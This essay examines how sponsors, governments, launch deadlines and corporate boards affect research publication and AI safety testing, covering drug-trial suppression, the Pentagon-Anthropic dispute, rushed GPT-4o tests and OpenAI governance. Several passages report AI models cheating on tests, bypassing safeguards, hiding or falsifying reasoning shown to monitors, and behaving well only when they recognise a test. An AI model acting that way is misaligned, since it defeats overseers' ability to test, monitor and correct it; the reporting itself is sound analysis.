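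The company said that, in a subgroup of 250 patients, those who took Remune had less virus in their blood than those on a placebo, and it objected when the researchers refused to include this analysis in their paper. BioCentury's *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news* reports that the researchers wrote in the paper that they had found no significant difference in that group. Subgroup results often mislead, because anyone who looks at enough groups will find one that did well by chance. The company's argument was stronger than most because it had planned from the start to study these patients, but it could have published its own analysis as a reply.

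On September 1, 2000, Immune Response began arbitration to stop Kahn and the university from publishing and sought $7 million to $10 million in damages. JAMA published the paper on November 1 anyway. The company's shares fell 24% that day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Immune Response Shares Fall 24%*. BioCentury's *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* put the lost market value at $39.4 million, several times the damages the company sought. With losses this large possible, a small company with one main drug has a strong reason to fight over the wording of a single paper.

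Immune Response also argued that all the trial's investigators should have had the chance to review and agree on a manuscript first. Review by colleagues is reasonable, but requiring researchers at 77 sites to agree could let any one of them hold up the paper.

In *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), UCSF joined Kahn in publicly rejecting the company's account. The university may have held firm because the Dong case had embarrassed it, or because it had tightened its checks on contracts before the trial began in 1996. Kahn may also have been unusual, since a person quoted by Morton said that investigators more typically compromise to avoid legal action or the loss of future funding.

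Dong's result threatened a drug's price, and Kahn's threatened a company's future. Neither researcher had found that a drug was dangerous, but the same clauses would have covered a report of deaths.

### How often sponsors delay or block results

In the same issue of JAMA as Dong's paper, David Blumenthal and colleagues published *Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (1997), a survey answered by 2,167 life scientists at US universities. About a fifth of them, 410 people, had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Some were waiting for a patent or protecting a scientific lead, but 28% of the 410 (about 115 people, or 5% of all respondents) wanted to slow the spread of undesired results. As Rennie noted, the figures do not show whether the sponsors or the scientists themselves wanted the delay.

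Rennie cited a 1994 Carnegie Mellon University study of research centres that universities ran with industry. Of the centres' agreements, 35% let sponsors delete information from papers and 53% let them delay publication. 30% allowed both, so 58% allowed at least one.

By 2005 most medical schools refused to sign the kind of clause that had bound Dong. Michelle Mello and colleagues surveyed research administrators at 107 US medical schools for *Academic Medical Centers' Standards for Clinical-Trial Agreements with Industry*. More than 85% said their office would not let a sponsor revise a manuscript or decide whether to publish it. The administrators agreed much less about other terms.

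| Term | Would allow | Would not allow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor drafts the manuscript | 50% | 40% | 11% |
| Sponsor bars researchers from sharing data after the trial | 41% | 34% | 24% |
| Sponsor inserts its own statistical analysis | 24% | 47% | 29% |

A sponsor has less need for a veto if it may write the first draft and keep the data from outsiders. Disputes also continued after contracts were signed: in the previous year, 75% of the administrators had seen one over payment, 30% over intellectual property, and 17% over control of or access to data. The survey covered what administrators said they would accept, but a school that badly wanted a particular trial might have accepted more.

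Later surveys, including the University of Virginia's, suggest that open obstruction is uncommon. For *Collaboration between Academics and Industry in Clinical Trials* (2018), Kristine Rasmussen and colleagues asked lead academic authors from 200 industry-funded trials in leading medical journals about working with the company. Of the 80 who replied, three said the company had delayed publication and nine reported disagreements with the company. Most found the collaboration beneficial. But the survey covered only published trials, so it would have missed any that a sponsor had suppressed.

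### When the sponsor is also the employer

An AI company that studies its own models can control the results without a university contract, because it employs the researchers, owns their results and decides what they may publish. Some companies have also used agreements to keep employees quiet after they leave.

The best-known dispute of this kind began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside Google about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. These risks included the models' energy use and the prejudices they absorb from internet text. Google's managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru says Google fired her.

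Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored too much relevant research and that the team had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. These are normal complaints from a reviewer. But removing the employees' names would not have fixed any of the alleged errors, so Google must have been at least partly concerned about having its name on the criticism. The paper came out in March 2021.

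Companies have since become more secretive about research in general. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Staff also said that the company had blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it might look like an attack on a rival. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers about security flaws.

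*WIRED* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economics team had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced growing tension between rigorous analysis and advocacy for the company. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them, because it was the one putting AI into the world.

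Both reports rely heavily on unnamed staff, and neither shows that a company hid evidence of an imminent danger. A six-month embargo on a new training method mostly hurts rival companies, but the same embargo on a paper about a safety failure could hurt the public, because a company could release another model with the same fault in that time.

### Good reasons for secrecy

Sponsors have legitimate reasons to restrict publication. A company may lose its right to a patent if a researcher describes the invention before the company applies, and a short, fixed delay in publication solves that problem. Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a method for training an AI model may lose its value whenever it becomes public. If companies could not keep any secrets, they would probably pay for less research and give fewer outsiders access to their systems.

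Publishing can also be dangerous. A paper that explains how to get past an AI model's safeguards may help criminals before the developer can repair them. Security researchers usually tell the developer privately, allow some time for a repair and then publish. But a company can claim that publishing any embarrassing flaw would be dangerous. The claim is more believable when the company sets a deadline, or when an outsider who could act on the problem, such as a regulator, already has the details.

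In most cases a contract can let researchers warn people about a risk while keeping sensitive details confidential. Olivieri's patients needed to know that the drug might be failing, but they did not need its formula. Similarly, an AI researcher can often report that a safeguard fails without publishing the exact method for defeating it.

Universities are reluctant to insist on such terms because they fear that research money would go to what Rennie called "more compliant places" as institutions lowered their ethical standards to compete. He recommended that the national associations of universities and medical colleges set common standards for contracts, so that a sponsor could not get easier terms by moving to another university.

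### The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic

A customer can also use competition between suppliers to get limits removed, as the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) did in its dispute with Anthropic. Most of the facts come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which treated them as undisputed except where noted.

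US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a human making the decision. The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a security problem, and while they were in force it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

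In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be very grave, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. A developer is well placed to make the first argument, which is a technical judgement, but has no special authority on the second, which is largely political.

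On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Their silence was a reason to change supplier, but not evidence that Claude was safe for these uses. Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security by labeling it a supply-chain risk, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits.

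Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws.

These measures made refusal far more expensive. An ordinary customer could only have cancelled the agreement, which was worth at most $200 million. Anthropic estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times as much. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed that deal's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor.

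### The government's argument

The best argument for the Pentagon is that it is democratically accountable. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut the military's budget, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. If every supplier added its own rules about which lawful operations it would support, private executives would gain influence over how the country fights. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor who keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty that the armed forces should not have to accept.

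The Pentagon also worried that a commander under attack might have to wait for Anthropic's approval. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

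These arguments support choosing a different supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. They are a much weaker justification for barring a military contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Allowing "all lawful uses" also doesn't fully address Amodei's point about surveillance, because something can be lawful simply because Congress has not yet considered it.

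### Two courts disagree

On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first of the two laws at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The company could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once deployed. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after Trump's order and Hegseth's announcement. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

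Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She left the Pentagon free to buy AI from other companies.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, under which the risk can come from anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length. Anthropic could not alter a model already in use, but it shaped the behaviour of each new version through training, and the military would need new versions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s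 blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges also took seriously the possibility that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation.

Both rulings can stand because the two laws define the risk differently. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin saw retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court saw a response to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. The second view gives less protection to a developer who wants to keep a safety limit, because the government may exclude a company for refusing its terms even if the company has a right to criticise it.

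Judge Karen Henderson dissented for a similar reason. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate and deceptive subversion, and warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. The majority answered that the law gives the defense secretary wide discretion over what goes into military systems. Two of the judges had suggested at the hearing in May that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier were reason enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every large AI model is unpredictable to some degree, so on that view the outcome depends mostly on whether the government trusts the supplier.

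On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

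## How launch dates cut into safety testing at AI companies

When executives fix a launch date and training finishes late, the lost time can come out of safety testing, the last large task before customers get the model. This pressure is less visible than an explicit demand because nobody has to overrule the safety team or dispute its findings. The Pentagon, by contrast, told Anthropic which limits it wanted removed, so Anthropic knew exactly what it was refusing.

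### The path from training to release

Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pre-training, which can take months, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection. During post-training, developers use sample answers and scores to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. Post-training produces a series of versions, and developers may keep adjusting the model until shortly before launch.

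Safety testing usually begins before post-training ends. Automated tests put thousands of questions to the model, while specialists in fields such as biology and hacking try to get dangerous help from it. An internal group reviews the results, and executives decide on release. In June 2026 OpenAI also agreed to let the US government review its models before release, under a voluntary executive order from President Trump (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

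Suppose a company plans eight weeks of testing before a launch on June 1, but post-training finishes five weeks late. If the launch date stays the same, the testers have three weeks. They can drop some tests or start on an earlier version while training continues. But the last weeks of training may give the model new skills or weaken its refusals, so results from the earlier version may not hold for the one customers get.

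A deadline also affects how people interpret test results. Suppose a model scores just above a danger threshold on one test and just below it on another. A team with a month to spare can design a better test, but a team with two days has to decide what the threshold means while colleagues who want to launch are waiting. But if the burden is on the team to show that the model is below the threshold, as at OpenAI, a shortage of time leads to more safeguards instead of fewer.

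Writing the safety report is the easiest task to postpone, because the product works without the report. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety report on it about three weeks later. During those weeks, people outside the company could use the model without being able to check how Google had tested it.

A company can also move safety staff or computing power to the product months before the launch, which may leave it without a good test to run when the model is ready. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) lists "temporal compression" among the ways a review can lose influence while formally staying in place. As development speeds up, reviewers still follow the procedure but have less time to examine anything. The study relies on public documents and reports about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft,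 so it describes the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

### What a week of testing can find

A simple calculation shows how much the lost weeks can matter. Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and testers need four weeks on average to find a flaw of that kind. Suppose also that discovery is equally likely at any moment, so a team that has searched for three weeks without success is no closer than when it began. The chance of finding the flaw within t weeks is then

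1 − e^(−t/4),

where e is about 2.718. One week of testing finds the flaw with a probability of about 22%, and eight weeks with about 86%.

The same formula shows how much a clean result should reassure an executive. The last column of the table assumes a 10% chance, before testing, that the model had such a flaw.

| Weeks of testing | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that the flaw exists after a clean result |
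|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 39% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 63% | 3.9% |
| 8 | 86% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 95% | 0.6% |

After a week of testing that finds nothing, the estimated chance that the model has the flaw falls only from 10% to 8%. Even if the testers' report is true, they have learned little. If the model has three flaws, each as hard to find as the first and independent of the others, a week of testing has about a 1% chance of finding all three, and eight weeks has about a 65% chance.

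The calculation also supports managers who want to stop testing at some point, because the first week adds 22 percentage points to the chance of finding the flaw, while the eighth adds less than four. Faster searching could also shorten testing. If better tools made the search eight times as fast, one week would give the same chance of finding the flaw as eight weeks at the original speed.

In real testing, the chance of finding a flaw can be higher or lower than the formula predicts. Testers often find obvious flaws on the first day, and the remaining ones are harder to find. Teams also need time to set up, and if that takes three of the seven days, the chance of finding the flaw in the first week drops from 22% to 13%. The formula also applies only if the tests can reveal the flaw. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, repeating the same test for another month will not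 help much.

### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of a launch date cutting into safety testing is OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI had invited employees to a party for the product before the tests began. Three people familiar with the launch told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

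All three were anonymous, but a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that the testing had taken place in a single week. This person, also unnamed, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said that the team was rethinking its approach. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful, and said that OpenAI would allow more time in future. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether a week was enough.

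The preparedness team had reasons to think the testing was adequate. In the weeks before the model arrived, it held "dry runs" and booked human testers in several cities so that they could start immediately. This preparation cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and dealt with setup time, but it could not give testers more days with the finished model.

In April the team had also agreed on a fallback with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible way to reduce the pressure, since a bad result would not cancel the launch. But a fallback helps only if the testers find the problem in time, and OpenAI had warned its Safety Advisory Group that the group would also have limited time to study the results.

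Employees had expected the model to pass, and nothing in the *Post*'s account suggests that the short tests missed a catastrophic danger. The employees complained that OpenAI had treated the new procedure as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February 2024, three months before the GPT-4o launch, had already seen a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

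The following year the *Financial Times* reported that testers had days, sometimes less than a week, to examine OpenAI's most powerful models, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarised the report, one current tester called the change reckless, and some researchers said the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. OpenAI replied that safety remained a priority and cited its automated tools and tests on "near final" versions of its models.

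Automation is a good answer if it speeds up the search enough, and a company that releases small updates every few weeks does not need six months to test each one. Testing a near-final version is a weaker answer, because the value of those tests depends on what the developer changes afterwards. An outsider would need to know which tests OpenAI ran on which version, and how much that version differed from the released one, to settle the question.

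### Safety teams that OpenAI broke up

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to prevent AI systems far more capable than those of the time from threatening humanity's survival or future. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. By that summer OpenAI had moved the team's members to other parts of the company.

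OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. The team was also concerned that a few companies might control too much of the technology. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that OpenAI told Campbell at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Team members could look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell saw none that would let her continue the work she cared about, and left. She testified that OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without such work, and that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products during her time there.

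When a company breaks up its safety team and moves the researchers into product groups, their work can continue, and they may catch problems earlier. But they then answer to managers with launch dates, and they no longer have their own team head to argue for staff and computing power when the product team wants them too.

In cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took massive computing power, like that OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. Campbell conceded that commercial AI products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The lawyers' question supports OpenAI's main defence of becoming more commercial. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*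 reported. If Altman is right, products fund safety research as well as compete with it. That would explain why OpenAI needs to launch products, but not why it had to launch a particular model on a particular day.

### Two disputes over the deployment safety board

A release gate is a review that a system must pass before release. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, used OpenAI's models in its own products, and in 2021 the two companies set up a joint gate called the Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, when a model crosses an agreed level of capability, the board reviews it before its first release or its use in a further product. The companies later used this process for GPT-4.

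In one disputed case, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI. In 2023 Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using "earlier models". GPT-4 did not exist in 2020, so Microsoft may have added it to a trial that was already running. If so, the new model could have reached the public without a launch announcement, and the change could have looked like routine product work.

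The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against adding an unreleased version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine too early, because it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange answers. Microsoft went ahead, and then had to limit the chatbot's replies when it behaved oddly, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Some Microsoft employees had worried that ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, would draw attention away from Bing, so OpenAI's own launch had helped create the competition that Microsoft faced.

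The other dispute concerns a different model. In a video deposition that Musk's lawyers played in court on May 6, 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*). According to AI Directory, a small technology site, Murati found that the account of Jason Kwon, another OpenAI executive, did not match Altman's. She made sure the model went through the board anyway.

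Murati gave this evidence under oath and would know what Altman had told her. She now runs a competing AI company, which is a reason for caution, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive when the board removed him in 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her testimony is good evidence that what Altman told her did not match what Kwon said, but weaker evidence that he lied, since executives can misunderstand legal advice.

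Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. If GPT-4 Turbo was the model Murati meant, this conflicts with the report that she got it reviewed. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert on nonprofit organisations for Musk's side, to assume that his account was true. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. This is the right standard, because people who may skip a review whenever they expect a good result will sometimes be wrong.

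SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Altman told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and denied fostering a "toxic culture of lying". OpenAI argued that Musk, who owns the rival developer xAI, was mainly trying to undermine a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Musk's motives are a good reason to distrust his lawyers' selection of evidence, but they do not explain why Altman and Kwon gave different accounts.

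Neither dispute involves a known injury. Nothing prevented Microsoft's engineers from giving users a model that the board had not approved. In the case Murati described, the review seems to have depended on one executive checking what she had been told.

### How safety policies changed under competition

Under Anthropic's original *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, only an extreme emergency could justify an exception to the company's promise to pause. The policy gave the example of a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

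OpenAI adopted a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

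In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. The conduct of other companies, which its policy had previously addressed in an emergency clause, became the policy's main argument.

The reasoning behind these clauses is sound for a single company. If anyone can already get the same dangerous help from a competitor's model, withholding another one protects few people. But when several companies reason this way at once, their combined risk can grow substantially. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% yearly risk of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is then about 4.9%. If one developer doubles its risk by relaxing its safeguards, the total rises to about 5.9%, and that company can truthfully say it added only one percentage point. If all five do the same, the total rises to 9.6%, nearly twice what it was.

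OpenAI's conditions offer some protection against this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Its promise to stay more protective than the other developer also guarantees less as that developer's standards fall.

Companies have also tightened their rules. OpenAI introduced its mandatory monitoring and training vetoes after the Hugging Face break-in, even though competition was at least as strong as in 2025. This suggests that a serious accident can outweigh the fear of falling behind, at least for a time. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since said that its pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, and has asked other developers to accept shared limits.

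### What staff told Axios in November 2026

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what release would mean feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Several employees at leading AI companies said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

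The sources gave technical reasons for their fears. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. Developers have also relied on a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. If so, the calculation above is too optimistic for these models, because the flaw may not show up however long testing lasts.

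OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. A past delay is stronger evidence than a promise, although Anthropic did not say how long the delay lasted or what it cost.

The unnamed sources' accounts are good evidence that the debate is real and that some well-informed people are frightened. A reporter who knows who the sources are can check that they work where they say they do, and two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same dispute. But their accounts can't show how many employees agree, because the two companies have thousands of staff and those who are worried have more reason to call a reporter. More sources also couldn't verify the main charge against executives,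 because it is a prediction about what they will do.

Anonymous accounts are much stronger evidence when the company confirms part of them, as OpenAI's preparedness team did about the week of GPT-4o tests, or when someone makes the same point publicly. Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", quoting an essay by chief executive Dario Amodei. At Anthropic, at least, the leadership shares some of the staff's concern about speed. Whether executives will act on that concern when a competitor is about to launch is still in dispute.

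### Delayed and restricted releases

Companies have sometimes held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, which supports Anthropic's concern. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. On June 9 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

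Governments can also press companies to slow down. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI, because of security concerns, to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages and let officials approve each customer's access. Months earlier, the same administration had punished Anthropic for keeping limits on Claude.

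OpenAI's pause in August 2026 affected training as well as release. Its new monitoring required extra computing power, which could stretch a ten-week training run to twelve weeks on the same chips. OpenAI accepted the delay even though Anthropic, one of its closest competitors, saw no need to pause, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

The delay to OpenAI's products looks short, however. OpenAI published its warning about Astra's cyberattack skills on August 18 and had launched GPT-6 Astra by September 4, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (Abdullahi, 2026). The gap of at most 17 days does not prove that OpenAI rushed, because it may have tested Astra for weeks before the warning and could have added safeguards before the launch. But the gap is too short to be strong evidence that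 safety concerns held the product back.

Many restrictions are smaller, such as OpenAI's decision in 2024 to launch GPT-4o on time but keep back some of its multimedia features while safety work continued. Partial releases like this let a company keep its launch date and still give the riskiest features more testing. They can also suit a company for reasons other than safety. For example, a developer short of computing power may prefer to serve fewer customers at first. Companies have reason to publicise the launches they delay, and unhappy employees have reason to publicise the ones that managers rush, so the number of known cases on each side is weak evidence of the usual practice.

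Some of Mills's sources would go further and keep the most capable models inside the companies. Launch dates would then matter less, but staff would still use the models. An unreleased model was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. A company that tests models mainly because it is about to release them would also have less reason to test those it keeps internal.

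## How boards, investors and employee shares affect safety decisions

The board of directors has the highest authority to settle disagreements between executives and safety staff about a launch or about using a risky model inside the company. The board can dismiss the chief executive, but it still needs investors' money and employees willing to stay. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 without securing either. Within a week, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board.

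### What a board can do and what it needs

A board appoints the chief executive and sets their pay. It can demand any internal document and order the company to postpone a release. In an ordinary company, stockholders elect the directors and can remove them, and the company often pays directors in shares, as Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains. A director who delays a profitable product may therefore lose money and eventually their seat.

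Most directors have other jobs and learn about a new model from the executives who want to launch it. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, later said the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A board can't postpone a release that it hears about afterwards. It can ask the safety team to report to it directly, but the team's members still depend on the chief executive for their jobs.

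A supplier can have more power over a board than an investor has. Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. Employees have similar power when only a few hundred people know how to build the product and a competitor would hire them all.

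### What the law requires of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company must act with care and put the company's interests before their own. Contrary to common belief, courts do not require them to maximise the share price. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. The rule would almost certainly protect a board that delayed a product for safety reasons, as well as one that launched it after an honest discussion.

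A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The law does not specify how much weight each gets, and the business judgment rule protects the balance the directors choose, so they can be cautious but are not required to be very cautious. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the duty, and they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. Someone harmed by an AI model might sue for damages, but could not sue over how the directors balanced these interests.

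Delaware courts are stricter with directors who do not try to learn about dangers. Since a 1996 case, directors have had a duty to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks, and not to knowingly ignore its warnings. Boeing's shareholders relied on this duty after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. They alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that the directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

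In September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery let shareholders' claims against Boeing's directors go ahead. Zurn had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, and the parties settled before a trial could test them. The directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to Boeing rather than to the victims' families, because the shareholders had sued on the company's behalf for its losses.

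An AI company's board would probably face the same duty, since a severe accident could ruin the company. The ruling gives directors a strong reason to create a safety committee and read its reports, but much less reason to act on a warning they have discussed and found unconvincing. A shareholder suit also covers only the harm to the company, which in the hypothetical project described earlier would be $2 billion of the possible $50 billion.

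### OpenAI's board dismisses Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board was formally more independent of investors than almost any other in the technology industry. The directors ran a nonprofit that controlled the for-profit company, and their legal duty was to the nonprofit's purpose. Investors had no vote on who sat on the board, and OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

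On November 17, four of the six directors (Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, and gave employees and investors little further explanation.

Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, then promised jobs to all of its employees. About 700 of the 770 signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that destroying the company would be consistent with its mission.

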